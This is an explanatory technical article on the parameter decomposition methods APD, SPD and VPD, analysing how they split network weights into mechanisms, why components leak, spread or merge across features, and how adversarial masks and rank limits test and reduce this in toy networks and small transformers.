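If feature 7 feeds into a neuron with strength 0.5 and the neuron affects output 7 with strength 0.8, the neuron's contribution is 0.4. Ignoring offsets, this is how much the neuron adds to output 7 when feature 7 is 1 and all the others are 0. A neuron with strengths of −0.5 and −0.8 also has a contribution of 0.4, but its ReLU outputs 0 unless feature 7 is negative.

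The researchers then repeated the calculation with the weights of each component and kept the maximum over components. Braun and colleagues found that individual APD components reproduced the target's pattern of neurons well, with some shrinkage. They attributed much of the shrinkage in this network to components sharing a feature's computation. They did not expect a perfect match, because the target's numbers can contain interference from other features that a single component would probably filter out.

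SPD's match was closer. In the one-layer network, Bushnaq and colleagues plotted the subcomponents' contributions for all 100 features against the target's and found very close agreement. The three-layer network gave a similar result, but in the two-layer network the subcomponents' contributions tended to be slightly too large. The researchers did not know why but suspected poor training settings.

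The two methods' results are not quite comparable because they used different formulas. For APD, the reading and output strengths both come from a single component, so if that component holds 90% of the right weights in each matrix, the contribution falls to 81%. For SPD, only the reading strengths come from a single subcomponent, and the output strengths come from the whole of W_out. This is reasonable if W_out is a single mechanism, but it makes shrinkage less likely to appear. The comparison therefore supports SPD's split of W_in more than its treatment of W_out.

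Taking the maximum also leaves out most of what a component does. Suppose one APD component carries all the weights for features 7 and 31. It is the best match for both features, and its neurons agree with the target's for each. Neither comparison includes the component's effect on the other feature, so both plots look clean. Braun and colleagues found by ablation that some components in this network partly represented a second feature, although the plots matched well.

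The maximum may also combine several components. Braun and colleagues describe the result as the contributions of the predominant component, but their formula as printed can take the largest value separately for each neuron. If half of a feature's neurons were in component A and half in component B, a maximum for each neuron would show the complete set of neurons. A researcher can avoid both problems by calculating every component's contributions to every feature and keeping the whole table.

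### A network in which every weight has an owner

Braun and colleagues could inspect whole components more directly in their hand-coded network, which has one numerical input and four control inputs. Each control input switches on its own function, a randomly chosen combination of a sine and a cosine. The network approximates each function with a separate set of 10 neurons, typically spread over two layers.

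Drawings of all four APD components show every weight, coloured by its function. Most of the weights in each component belonged to one function. But some output weights that belonged with two of the components seemed to have moved into others, and some components had weights where the target had none. The result was cherry-picked from many runs, and small changes to the training settings often led to very different results.

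They suggest that APD may struggle with this network because it is hand-coded, or that APD's simplicity penalty may discourage a component from having only a few weights in a layer. The decomposed network's outputs still matched the target's almost perfectly, and the mixing was visible only in a drawing of every weight.

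## Finding mixed components by ablation and tracing the cause

Braun and colleagues looked for mixing in the compressed-computation network by removing components and measuring how much the output changed. A drawing of every weight, which is enough to find mixing in the hand-coded network, doesn't show which weights are in the wrong component here because the features share neurons.

*Attribution-based parameter decomposition*, Apollo Research's post announcing the method (APD), blames the "mechanism mixing" in its results on batch top-k, the rule that fixes how many components APD can use across a batch.

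### How APD trains its components

APD starts from random components and adjusts them in many small steps. Each step uses a batch of inputs and has four stages:

1. APD runs the target model on each input and calculates how fast each output would change if each weight changed slightly. These rates are the gradients.
2. It uses the gradients to estimate how much each component matters to the output on that input. This estimate is the component's attribution.
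3. It selects the components with the highest attributions across the whole batch. The setting k is the average number per input, so one input may get three components and another none.
4. It runs the network again on each input with only the selected components, and adjusts them to bring the output closer to the target model's.

The attribution of component c on input x is

A_c(x) = √( (1/d) Σₒ (gₒ · P_c)² )

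Here d is the number of outputs, P_c is the component's weights, and gₒ is the gradient of output o. The dot product multiplies each weight in the component by the output's sensitivity to that weight and sums the results. This estimates how much output o would change if the whole component were removed.

The estimate assumes that the output changes at a constant rate as a component is removed. This can be badly wrong, so a stray weight can matter a great deal without affecting the attributions. Suppose a ReLU neuron receives 0.4 through component A and a stray −0.5 through component B. The total is −0.1, so the neuron outputs 0, and a slight change to either component leaves it at 0. Neither component gets any attribution from this neuron, but removing B would raise the neuron's output to 0.4.

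APD minimises a weighted sum of three losses. The faithfulness loss is the average squared difference between the target model's weights and the sum of the components. The minimality loss measures how far the output in stage 4 is from the target model's output. For the compressed-computation network, APD also compares neuron activity, because the components could otherwise learn to produce the right output in a different way.

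The simplicity loss raises the singular values of each selected component's matrices to a power p, which was 0.9 for this network, and adds them up. Suppose each feature's matrix has a single singular value of 1, and different features have orthogonal input and output directions. On an input with one feature, a component holding only that feature adds 1 to the loss, while one that merges it with another feature adds 2, so the loss discourages merging. It does much less to discourage spreading a feature across components. If two components hold 70% and 30% of one feature's matrix, their loss is 0.7^0.9 + 0.3^0.9, or about 1.06, only 6% more than if one component held the whole matrix.

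The faithfulness loss covers the case where all the components are on, and the minimality loss covers the case where only the selected ones are. None of these losses covers the case where some of the unselected components stay on. Filan asked whether APD could also train the unselected components to matter less on each input. Sharkey thought this might be useful but did not recall trying it. The team tried penalising all attributions instead of selecting a fixed number of components, but their early attempts worked less well, and they did not know why.

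### Removing half of the components

To test the cases in between, Braun and colleagues repeatedly removed a random half of the components from the decomposed network and compared its output with the target model's. In a "scrubbed" run, they kept the components responsible for the features in the input and removed 50 of the others. In an "anti-scrubbed" run, they removed 50 components, including the responsible ones. The names come from causal scrubbing, an earlier method for testing explanations of how a network works.

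If every component were clean, scrubbed runs would have almost no error and anti-scrubbed runs would have a large one. Now suppose that component 42 holds 70% of feature 42's weights, and component 7, which mainly serves feature 7, holds the other 30%. Suppose also that the neurons should add 1 to output 42, and that they fall short in proportion to the missing weights. On an input with only feature 42, the squared errors in that output are:

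| | Component 7 stays | Component 7 goes |
|---|---|---|
| Scrubbed: component 42 stays | 0 | 0.09 |
| Anti-scrubbed: component 42 goes | 0.49 | 1 |

A random half includes component 7 about half the time, so each kind of run produces two groups of errors. In the scrubbed runs, the ablation sometimes removes component 7, which takes away part of feature 42. In the anti-scrubbed runs, component 7 sometimes remains and supplies part of the missing feature, which makes the error smaller.

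Braun and colleagues did a set of runs with only feature 42 present and found that removing unrelated components changed the output slightly and barely affected its overall shape. Across the training data, scrubbed runs had much smaller errors than anti-scrubbed runs, which suggests that most components specialise in one feature. But the distribution of errors had two peaks in both kinds of run, which the researchers attributed to components that partly represent a secondary feature.

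The high peak in the scrubbed runs is better evidence of mixing than the low peak in the anti-scrubbed runs. With 100 features that each occur 1% of the time, about 37% of inputs contain no feature. Half of the features that do occur are negative, so their ReLU is 0. On such inputs, removing even a clean component should do little harm. A large error in a scrubbed run is harder to explain without mixing, because the run keeps all the components responsible for the input's features.

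Some of that error may come from W_out, though. Each APD component includes a piece of this matrix, which Bushnaq and colleagues later concluded should stay whole. Removing half the pieces could cause errors even if W_in were split cleanly. Researchers could separate the two effects by repeating the test on W_in alone.

A full merge can pass the test. Suppose one component holds all the weights for features 7 and 31, and the researcher lists it as responsible for both. Scrubbed runs keep it whenever either feature is present, so their errors are small. Anti-scrubbed runs remove it in the same cases, so their errors are large. A clean component would give the same results. The researcher could find the merge by removing each component separately on inputs that contain only one feature, for every feature. With 100 components and 100 features, that takes 10,000 combinations, which is manageable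 for a network this small.

The test also requires the researcher to know which components are responsible for an input. Here the researchers chose the features themselves and could match each one to the component that computes it. In a language model, they would have no list of features. They could keep whichever components had high attributions, but a component with a stray piece of an active feature might have a high attribution too. That component would then stay on in the scrubbed runs, and the leak would cause no error.

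Braun and colleagues also use these results to check that unused components can be removed in any combination, as their definition of a mechanism requires. The check is partial because the test only removes components completely, while their definition also covers scaling them down.

### Running one component at a time

A second test measures how much each feature is spread across components. Braun and colleagues ran the decomposed network on inputs with a single feature, using only the component with the highest attribution. If each feature has a complete component of its own, one component should be enough.

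For a sizeable minority of features, the errors were large when the network could use only one component, but they were low for every feature when it could use as many as it had in training, an average of 1.28 per input. Features with large errors in the one-component test also tended to activate more components under the normal setting, and those extra components contained the rest of the features' computation.

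This result shows spreading, but not that every extra component has a feature of its own. APD started with 130 components for the 100 features because, during training, some components stop responding to any input. A spare component that survives could hold part of one feature without mixing it with another. The scrubbed runs have the same limitation, so a researcher has to check what each extra component does on other inputs.

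The researchers then trained APD with k set to 1 instead of 1.28. This reduced spreading, so fewer features had large errors in the one-component test. But it also increased merging, so more components fully represented two features.

### Why both settings cause mixing

Counting the features in a batch helps to explain this. A batch of 256 inputs gives the 100 features 25,600 chances to occur, each with a probability of 1%. On average, 256 of them are active, with a standard deviation of √(25,600 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 16. The two values of k compare as follows:

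| | k = 1.28 | k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Places for active components in a batch | 328 | 256 |
| Active features on average | 256 | 256 |
| Spare places on average | 72 | 0 |
| Batches with too few places | fewer than 1 in 100,000 | about half |
| More common problem | spreading | full merges |

With k at 1.28, the limit is about 4.5 standard deviations above the average number of features. Braun and colleagues chose a high value so that APD could learn from inputs with many features and would rarely have to use one component for two features. But APD also has to fill the 72 spare places with surplus components. Stage 4 adjusts every selected component, including the surplus ones, to help reproduce the output, so a surplus component can learn part of a feature that another component already computes.

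When k is 1, the batches with too few places are short by about 13 on average. A merged component can cover two features while taking up one place, which lowers the minimality loss on those batches but raises the simplicity loss.

These figures use the batch size that Braun and colleagues give when they discuss the choice of k. Their training details list a batch size of 2,048 instead, which makes the average 2,048 features and the standard deviation about 45. A k of 1.28 then provides 2,621 places, which is nearly 13 standard deviations above the average and far more than APD needs to avoid running short. At this batch size, a k of 1.10 would give the same margin of 4.5 standard deviations and cut the surplus from 28% to 10%.

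A larger batch with a smaller k might therefore reduce both problems. Braun and colleagues say that batch size usually had little effect on their results, but they don't report trying this combination.

The count probably isn't the whole explanation, because it assumes that every active feature needs a component. Half of the active features are negative, and the neurons should add almost nothing for those. If only the positive features need components, a batch of 256 inputs needs about 128 places, and even k = 1 provides more than enough. A shortage of places also doesn't always cause merging. In the 5-feature toy model of superposition, APD had fewer places than active features and still learned a separate component for each feature.

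Merging also goes against the objective that APD is meant to approximate. Braun and colleagues derive their losses from the number of bits needed to describe which components are active and how strongly. With C components in total, each active component requires log₂C bits to identify it, plus α bits for each unit of its rank.

Two features could either have separate rank-one components or share a merged component of rank two. When only one feature is present, the merged component takes α more bits to describe. When both are present, it takes log₂C fewer, where C is the number of components, because there is one component to identify instead of two. With 130 components, log₂C is about 7. Two independent features that each occur 1% of the time appear alone about 198 times as often as they appear together. Merging would therefore shorten the description only if α were below about 0.035 bits,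 which is far too little to record a component's strength.

So merging these features does not improve APD's idealised objective. The merges more likely come from the approximations that make training practical, such as batch top-k.

This argument assumes that higher-rank components take longer to describe. A commenter on the Apollo Research post questioned this, seeing no reason why recording the strength of a rank-two component should take two numbers instead of one. Without the extra number, the merged component's description would be no longer on inputs with one feature and shorter on inputs with both, so merging would always be favoured. A team member replied that they meant to record each rank-one piece separately, but agreed that this part of the mathematics was still unsatisfying. Penalising rank is a reasonable way to prevent merging, but its derivation from description length is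 less secure.

Choosing k relied on knowing which mechanisms to expect. Sharkey told Filan that the team could search for values of k that produced them. Nobody knows what k should be for a realistic network, and Bushnaq and colleagues give this as one reason for developing SPD, which learns how many subcomponents each input needs.

### More merging in two layers

Braun and colleagues repeated their tests on the two-layer version of the network. Removing half the components gave similar results, and the choice of k involved the same trade-off. But more components represented two features in the two-layer network than in the one-layer network.

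The extra layer may not be the only reason, because the researchers also changed the training settings. They raised the weight of the minimality loss from 1 to 2 and lowered the weight of the simplicity loss from 10 to 7. Merging lowers the minimality loss and raises the simplicity loss, so both changes could have favoured merging. The loss weights aren't exactly comparable, though, because components in the two-layer network have twice as many matrices to penalise. Training was also shorter, at 10,000 steps instead of 40,000.

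### Forcing components to have rank one

The two-layer network also provided the first evidence for a different remedy. Braun and colleagues required every component to have a rank-one matrix in each place where it has weights. No component then fully represented two features. The large errors in the one-component test almost disappeared, even with k at 1.28. Braun and colleagues call this "the best of both worlds", because APD no longer had to trade spreading against merging.

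Full merges are absent, as expected, because a rank-one matrix can't write in two different directions. The reduction in spreading is more informative, because a rank-one constraint still allows two components to hold 70% and 30% of the same feature. But if the second component already has a feature of its own, adding 30% of another one in the right direction would raise its rank to two. A surplus component then has little to contribute, so training is less likely to change it.

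This evidence comes from one small network, and Braun and colleagues present it in online figures without giving scores in the paper. Apollo Research also report, without details, that restricting rank tends to make APD more stable. They proposed first decomposing a network into rank-one pieces and then grouping them into larger components. Without the grouping, the rank-one constraint would split mechanisms that have a higher rank, such as the shared identity matrix in the second section.

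### Mixing that a rank limit cannot prevent

The hand-coded network contains a kind of mixing that a rank-one constraint would allow. All of its neurons write to a single output value, so each layer's output matrix has rank one no matter how many functions it helps compute. A component can therefore hold the output weights of two functions in the same layer without increasing its rank.

This fits the cherry-picked run in the previous section, in which one component had lost its output weights in the first layer and another had lost them in the second. It is also compatible with Braun and colleagues' suggestion that the simplicity loss causes this, since moving a few output weights into a component that already writes to the same place adds little to that loss.

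Surplus places could also have contributed. The team trained APD on batches of 10,000 inputs. On average, about 2,000 functions were active in a batch, and APD had 2,217 places. The 2,217 places are about five standard deviations above the average, a margin similar to the one in the compressed-computation network.

Sharkey blamed gradient-based attributions for much of the trouble with this network. But in the discussion of the Apollo Research post, a team member wrote that they had also calculated attributions by removing components one at a time, mostly on the hand-coded network, and noticed little difference. Inaccurate gradients therefore seem unlikely to be the main cause of the misplaced weights.

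## Learning which components each input needs

Braun and colleagues removed random halves of APD's components only after training, to check the result. SPD ablates components randomly during training, which Bushnaq and colleagues credit Heimersheim with suggesting. Before that suggestion, they had used an early version of the random-ablation loss only to evaluate finished decompositions.

SPD also drops batch top-k. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes the method as learning a causal importance function "instead of hard-coding top-k".

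### How SPD trains its subcomponents

SPD writes every weight matrix as a sum of C rank-one subcomponents, where C can be larger than the rank of the matrix. The write and read vectors start out random, and each training step adjusts them in six stages:

1. SPD runs the target model on a batch of inputs. It records the outputs and the activations that enter each weight matrix.
2. For each subcomponent, it takes the dot product of the read vector and the incoming activations. The result is the inner activation, which measures how strongly the subcomponent responds to the input.
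3. A very small neural network, one for each subcomponent, turns the inner activation into a causal importance g between 0 and 1.
4. SPD draws a random number r between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent and multiplies the subcomponent by the mask m = g + (1 − g)r.
5. It runs the model again with the masked subcomponents in place of the original weights, and compares the output with the target model's.
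6. It changes the subcomponents and the small networks slightly to reduce the total loss.

Each subcomponent's mask is equally likely to fall anywhere between its importance, g, and 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 always keeps its full strength, while one with an importance of 0 can have any strength from zero to full. With an importance of 0.95, it loses at most 5% of its strength.

The total loss has four terms:

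L = L_faithfulness + β₁ L_stochastic + β₂ L_layerwise + β₃ Σ gᵖ

The faithfulness loss is the same as in APD. The stochastic loss is the output error from stage 5. The layerwise loss is the same error when SPD masks only one matrix at a time, which gives a less noisy signal. The last term adds up the importances of all subcomponents, each raised to a power p. Without it, SPD could give every subcomponent an importance of 1 and never ablate anything.

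For the one-layer compressed-computation network, Bushnaq and colleagues set β₁ and β₂ to 1, β₃ to 0.00001 and p to 2. Each importance network has one hidden layer of 16 neurons. One random mask per subcomponent was enough at each step.

SPD's penalty on importance discourages spreading the weights an input needs across several subcomponents, which APD's simplicity loss hardly did. If two subcomponents each hold half of those weights, SPD can't remove either of them, so both have an importance close to 1 and the penalty doubles, even when it is squared. A squared penalty on activations would be a poor choice for a sparse autoencoder because it rewards splitting. One unit with activation 1 gets a penalty of 1, but two units with activation 0.5 get only 0.25 each.

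SPD also trains more of the decomposition at once. In APD, the output error trains only the selected components. In SPD, even a subcomponent with an importance of 0 is usually partly on, so training can correct its weights if they disturb the output.

### What a leak costs under random masks

Suppose the component for feature 7 also holds a share e of feature 31's weights, and the component for feature 31 holds the rest. If the input contains only feature 31, the neurons should add 1 to output 31. Any missing weights reduce this amount proportionally.

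The component for feature 31 has an importance of 1 and stays whole. If the component for feature 7 has an importance of 0, its mask m is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the output falls short by e(1 − m). The average value of (1 − m)² is 1/3, so

expected squared error = e²/3

A leak of 30% produces an error of 0.03, and a leak of 10% produces an error of 0.0033. Cutting the leak to a third cuts the error to a ninth, so removing the last few percent of leakage barely lowers the training loss.

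Rank-one subcomponents usually leak slightly differently, because the columns of each subcomponent all lie along a single write vector. If subcomponent 7 reads feature 31 with strength e and its write vector has length 1, masking removes a vector of length e(1 − m) from the layer's output. The average squared length of this error is again e²/3.

SPD can avoid the error by giving subcomponent 7 a high importance on feature 31. The expected squared error then falls to e²(1 − g)²/3, but the importance adds β₃g² to the loss. If the stochastic loss averages the squared error over the network's 100 outputs, the cheapest compromise is

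g = e² / (e² + 300β₃)

With β₃ at 0.00001, this gives:

| Leaked share e | Squared error if g = 0 | Cheapest importance g |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.0300 | 0.97 |
| 0.10 | 0.0033 | 0.77 |
| 0.03 | 0.0003 | 0.23 |
| 0.01 | 0.00003 | 0.03 |

The calculation leaves out the layerwise loss, which would raise the importances somewhat. The last column also gives the total loss the leak adds on this input, as a fraction of the loss from one fully important subcomponent. A 30% leak adds only a little more loss than a 10% leak, because SPD can compensate for either by raising the importance of one extra subcomponent. A 1% leak adds about 3% as much loss as a fully important subcomponent.

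Small leaks therefore increase the loss only slightly. In an idealised setting with no noise between batches, exact arithmetic and no influence from inactive mechanisms, Bushnaq and colleagues argue that any β₃ above zero would make the desired decomposition the best one. Real networks don't meet the last condition, because features in superposition interfere with one another. The researchers advise keeping the reconstruction losses no larger than this interference could plausibly cause. A leak that increases the loss by less than that is hard to distinguish from the interference.

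### Leaks that cancel, and merges

Random masks also expose stray weights that a simpler ablation would miss. For example, three subcomponents might have write vectors of length 1 that point 120 degrees apart, and each might read feature 31 with a stray strength of 0.3. Their contributions cancel, so keeping all three has no effect on feature 31, and neither does removing all three. APD's training could therefore miss the stray weights.

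SPD masks the three subcomponents independently, so they rarely cancel. Each one adds e²/12 to the expected squared error, for a total of 0.0225. The error is largest, at 0.09, when the masks leave one subcomponent whole and remove the other two. VPD later added masks chosen to find such cases.

This matters for W_in because its 100 write vectors share a 50-dimensional space, where many sets of stray weights could cancel. In the VPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues count both members of a cancelling pair as important if neither can be removed on its own. SPD must then either incur a penalty for the pair on every input where it matters or remove the stray weights.

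Masks do not prevent a subcomponent from merging two features whose columns lie on the same line. The merged subcomponent can have an importance of 1 whenever either feature is present, without causing any reconstruction error. Its importance penalty is the same as that of two clean subcomponents on inputs with one feature, and lower on inputs with both.

The VPD paper gives an extreme theoretical example with 64 rank-one circuits in layers of width 21. Only one circuit is active at a time. The circuits form groups of eight that start or end at the same neurons, and the eight matrices in a group add up to another rank-one matrix. Splitting that sum into its eight parts does not lower the penalty on importance.

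### One subcomponent for each feature

Bushnaq and colleagues tested which subcomponents SPD treats as important in the compressed-computation network by using inputs with a single feature set to 0.75. For each of the 100 features, only that feature's own subcomponent in W_in had high importance.

In the plot of these importances, the subcomponents are sorted to place each feature's highest value on the diagonal. Sorting can produce a diagonal, but it can't remove importances elsewhere, so the empty space around the diagonal is evidence of a one-to-one match.

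SPD's use of 100 subcomponents in W_in is weaker evidence, because the one-layer run started with exactly 100 per matrix and could not have found more. It could have found fewer, as it did in W_out, where it used 50. APD had 30 spare components that could take up part of a feature, but SPD had none in W_in, so the two methods weren't tested under the same conditions.

The deeper networks fill this gap. SPD started with 400 subcomponents per matrix in the two-layer network and 500 in the three-layer network. It still found one component for each feature:

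| | One layer | Two layers | Three layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 100 | 100 | 102 |
| Neurons per layer | 50 | 25 | 17 |
| Initial subcomponents per matrix | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Components found in the input matrices | 100 | 100 | 102 |
| Rank of the shared output component | 50 | 50 | 51 |
| Training steps | 30,000 | 50,000 | 200,000 |

In the two-layer network, each input matrix has a rank of at most 25, but SPD split it into 100 useful subcomponents. A component for one feature consists of one subcomponent from each layer. The researchers knew which subcomponents belonged together because the same input feature made both important. Without that knowledge, they could mistakenly group two clean subcomponents for different features into one mixed component.

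APD struggled with networks deeper than two layers, so SPD's success with three is a clear improvement. But Bushnaq and colleagues note that the results for both deeper networks depend on the random seed, possibly because some starting points are unfavourable. They don't say how many seeds failed.

The two-layer result has another flaw. Neuron contributions tend to be slightly too large, and this skew is unexplained. If the excess comes from the input matrices and the subcomponents sum to the original weights, other subcomponents must hold negative amounts of the same weights to offset it. This would be leakage if those subcomponents have features of their own.

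Some of the skew could come from taking the maximum over all subcomponents, since a maximum over 400 candidates is more likely to pick up a stray high value than one over 100. This can't be the whole explanation, because the three-layer network had 500 candidates and no skew. Training may also have stopped too early. The two-layer run ended after 50,000 steps, while the three-layer run took about 70,000 to settle at the same learning rate. Bushnaq and colleagues report no experiment on the cause of the skew.

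### Choosing the penalty on importance

SPD has no k, but it still requires choosing β₃. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed the one-layer network with several values of β₃ and plotted the importances for each.

When β₃ was too low, several subcomponents of W_in were important for the same feature. Using two subcomponents where one would do adds only about β₃ to the loss on each input, so when β₃ is very small, combining them into one barely lowers the loss.

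The formula for the best importance shows why importances fell far below 1 when β₃ was too high. For a subcomponent that holds all of a feature's weights, e is 1, and the best importance is 0.997 with β₃ at 0.00001 but only 0.77 with β₃ at 0.001. At 0.77, the mask would remove on average 11.5% of the weights the input needs.

High values of β₃ also produced small secondary importances. The researchers describe them in W_out, whose pieces, like those of the matrix 5I, can't each respond to only one feature. These importances are a sign that W_out was split badly. They are little evidence about leakage in W_in, although at first glance they resemble the secondary features in APD's components.

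The researchers could recognise the right value of β₃ because they knew what W_in should contain. They also suggest checks that work without this knowledge. The sum of the unmasked subcomponents should perform as well as the target model, and at least some importances should reach 1 on most inputs. If none do, β₃ is probably too high.

A β₃ that is too low is harder to notice, because the output is accurate and many importances are at 1, as they would be if the network really used several mechanisms for each feature. One remedy would be to raise β₃ until reconstruction starts to get worse, and then see which subcomponents have dropped out.

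Bushnaq and colleagues call β₃ much more forgiving than k. Goodfire, which employs SPD's authors, announced the method in *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition*. The announcement also calls SPD more robust than APD but says it "still exhibits non-trivial sensitivity".

### Whether SPD's components are free of secondary features

Bushnaq and colleagues use plots of predicted importances and neuron contributions to support their claim that SPD's masks lack APD's secondary features. The appendices give the design of the importance networks, the training settings, more contribution plots and the algorithm, but they include neither a repeat of APD's ablation test nor a version of it with one component at a time.

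The plot of importances is still useful indirect evidence. On an input of 0.75, a 10% leak would have an optimal importance of about 0.65, which would be easy to see, and the plot for W_in shows no such values at the chosen β₃. A 1% leak would have an importance of about 0.02, which is easy to miss. So if the importance networks are well trained, the plot makes large leaks in W_in unlikely but doesn't rule out small ones.

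Negative leaks could be harder to notice. Each importance network receives a single number, the inner activation of its own subcomponent. Bhagat and colleagues found that the input weights in their equivalent network are mostly non-negative, so a negative feature tends to push its neurons below zero, where the ReLU turns them off. The subcomponent for that feature can then have an importance of 0.

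Now suppose subcomponent 7 reads feature 31 with a strength of −0.3. When feature 31 is positive, subcomponent 7 has a negative inner activation, just as it does when feature 7 is negative. Its importance network can't distinguish the two cases, so it may give an importance near 0 in both, even though removing the subcomponent would disturb feature 31. Bushnaq and colleagues expect that larger models will need more flexible importance functions, such as ones that receive the inner activations of all subcomponents.

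Such an error would increase the stochastic loss, because SPD in effect runs an ablation test at every training step. But the loss is an average over all inputs, and feature 31 is positive on only 0.5% of them. If a 30% leak causes a squared error of 0.03 on each of those inputs, it adds 0.00015 to the average, before dividing by the number of outputs. The overall loss could easily be low despite a few bad leaks. Separate errors for each feature would be much more informative, but the SPD paper doesn't give them.

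Leaks in W_in can also be measured without any ablation. In the VPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues distinguish a subcomponent's causal importance from its activation, which is the inner activation multiplied by the length of the write vector:

a = ‖u‖ (v · x)

Here x stands for the activations that enter the matrix. A subcomponent can have a large activation but no importance if later parts of the network suppress its effect. A table of the activations of all 100 subcomponents on each of the 100 features would show every stray reading in W_in, including the negative ones and those that cancel. Repeating APD's ablation test on W_in, with W_out unchanged, would show how much the stray readings affect the output.

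Even if these checks confirmed that SPD's subcomponents are cleaner, random masking might not be the main reason. Braun and colleagues had already removed most of APD's mixing in the two-layer network by limiting components to rank one, while keeping batch top-k. SPD keeps that limit but also changes how it selects components, removes the simplicity loss and adds random masks. The SPD paper reports no run that changes only one of these. Training SPD with every mask set exactly to g would remove the randomness and show how much it contributes.

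## Checking a language model with no known answer

In the toy networks, researchers could compare a component with a known column of weights or present one feature at a time. Neither check is possible in a language model, because researchers have no list of its features. They can still remove subcomponents and measure how much worse the model performs, examine the text on which each subcomponent is needed, and test whether a second decomposition produces the same subcomponents. Each of these checks misses some kinds of mixing.

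### Two early tests on transformers

Casper Christensen and Logan Riggs Smith applied SPD to transformers, the networks behind language models, in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*. A transformer reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token at every position. Its attention layers move information between positions, and its MLP layers, which consist of neurons, process each position separately.

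Their first network had two attention layers. In its task, a special token appears twice in a sequence of 64 tokens, once at a random place and once at the end, and the network has to output the token that followed the first appearance. This takes two steps. At the position after the first special token, the network has to record which token came before. At the last position, it then has to find that earlier position and copy its token. The researchers knew which steps to expect, but not which weights should carry them out.

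SPD started with 100 subcomponents in each of the six matrices. In each of five matrices, it ended up using only one, mostly at the positions where the two steps need it. In the sixth, which carries the identity of the copied token, it used 11, about five at a time. Christensen and Riggs Smith think one direction could not distinguish 128 possible tokens. Each of the 11 subcomponents must serve many tokens, so they may be pieces of one shared map, like the pieces of the identity matrix in the toy model of superposition.

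The decomposed network's output was almost identical to the original's, with a divergence of about 0.0001, but the attention patterns in the first attention layer differed much more, with a divergence of 0.385. Some of this difference may be harmless, because only the last prediction counted in training, and a layer with no active subcomponents at a position spreads its attention evenly. Still, comparing only the outputs can miss changes inside the network.

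They then decomposed OpenAI's GPT-2-small using only two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant and basketball and one about Tiger Woods and golf. SPD needed 96 subcomponents. Two in the first MLP layer were active only on parts of Bryant's name, and one only on "Woods". The researchers then edited the original weights to remove whatever read along each subcomponent's read vector and wrote along its write vector. This sharply reduced the probability of the correct sport and left unrelated facts largely unaffected. They also tried the edit on 100 synthetic facts to check that it did more than overfit one example.

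This is a fairly direct check for leakage between facts. It could miss leakage into functions the facts don't test, such as grammar or computer code. Training SPD on two sentences gave it no incentive to keep such functions separate. The edit also removes anything that other subcomponents contribute along the same directions, so it tests a pair of directions more than a subcomponent.

With so little data, SPD could even produce a mechanism that the original model didn't have. Christensen and Riggs Smith often saw it add new computation to components the original model hardly used, typically in the last layer, which let the other layers stay sparse. They countered this by replacing only a random subset of layers at a time, since a made-up mechanism tends not to work with the original layers around it.

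### The model that VPD decomposed

Bushnaq and colleagues trained their target model, a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, on part of the Pile, a large collection of text. They used the same collection for the decomposition. They used VPD to split 24 weight matrices, six per layer, which hold about 28 million of the parameters. They left out the matrices that turn tokens into activations and activations back into tokens.

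Each layer started with 9,728 subcomponents, which makes 38,912 in total:

| Layer | Alive after training | Needed per position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,709 | 44.6 |
| 2 | 848 | 18.9 |
| 3 | 1,943 | 49.5 |
| 4 | 3,472 | 92.0 |
| Total | 9,972 | 205.0 |

A subcomponent counts as alive here if its average importance is above one in a million, and as needed at a position if its importance there is above 0. On average, a position needs about 2% of the alive subcomponents, or between eight and nine per matrix.

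VPD uses one transformer to predict all the importances from the activations entering all 24 matrices, whereas SPD uses separate small networks. Going by its published dimensions, the transformer has over 500 million parameters, about eight times as many as the target model. It can distinguish two features that produce the same inner activation in a subcomponent, which SPD's small networks could not.

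Bushnaq and colleagues also corrected a fault in SPD that let some masks fall slightly below zero. After this fix, most of the spurious splitting that SPD had shown under a high importance penalty disappeared.

For each matrix, the difference between the matrix and the sum of its subcomponents goes into a remainder. The remainder always has an importance of zero, so VPD has to reproduce the output without relying on it. VPD also penalises each subcomponent according to how often it is needed, which favours splitting a subcomponent that serves two functions.

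### Masks that do the most damage

VPD keeps SPD's formula for the masks, m = g + (1 − g)r, where g is the importance. It draws r at random and also runs an optimiser to search for the values of r that push the output furthest from the target model's. Each step uses the gradient of the error to move every r in the direction that increases the error, then clips r to between 0 and 1. After a few steps, VPD adjusts the subcomponents to reduce the error under the resulting masks.

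Suppose that feature 31 should add 1 to some output, and that subcomponents with an importance of 0 also hold weights for it. The squared errors depend on how the leak is divided:

| Leaked weights | Average with random masks | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| One leak of 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Ten leaks of 0.03, all positive | 0.023 | 0.09 |
| Ten leaks of 0.03, five positive and five negative | 0.00075 | 0.0225 |

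In the last row, the leaks cancel if all ten subcomponents are on and have no effect if all ten are off. With random masks they cancel approximately, and the output is typically wrong by about 0.03. The optimiser can keep the five positive leaks and remove the five negative ones, which makes the output wrong by 0.15. That is more than five standard deviations from the average for random masks, so they would almost never produce it.

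For leaks that cancel like this, the worst squared error is 3n times the average under random masks, where n is the number of leaks. With 100 leaks, it is 300 times as large. A language model has thousands of unneeded subcomponents at every position, so it could have many leaks that random masks hardly reveal.

Subcomponents that are never needed can also hold stray weights. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* uses a later variant of VPD that keeps the adversarial masks and shrinks these subcomponents towards zero during training, which leaves fewer places for stray weights.

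Bushnaq and colleagues say that an optimiser with complete freedom would be too strict. In a network with superposition, circuits that an input doesn't use still add a little interference, which mostly cancels. The optimiser could remove only the negative interference and cause a large error, even if every circuit were clean. On a single input, cancelling interference looks just like the cancelling leaks in the table.

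They therefore restrict the optimiser so that it has to find faults that recur across texts. During evaluation, each subcomponent has one value of r for all the texts in a batch. During training, each place in the batch has its own values, but these carry over to the next batch and change only three times per training step. This gives the optimiser little chance to tune them to one text.

### How well the decomposition withstands attack

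Bushnaq and colleagues tested the finished decomposition by restarting the optimiser from scratch on a batch of 128 texts and running it for more steps. They measured the KL divergence between the two models' predictions, which is 0 when the models' probabilities match for every possible next token.

| Optimisation steps | KL divergence from target |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
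| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

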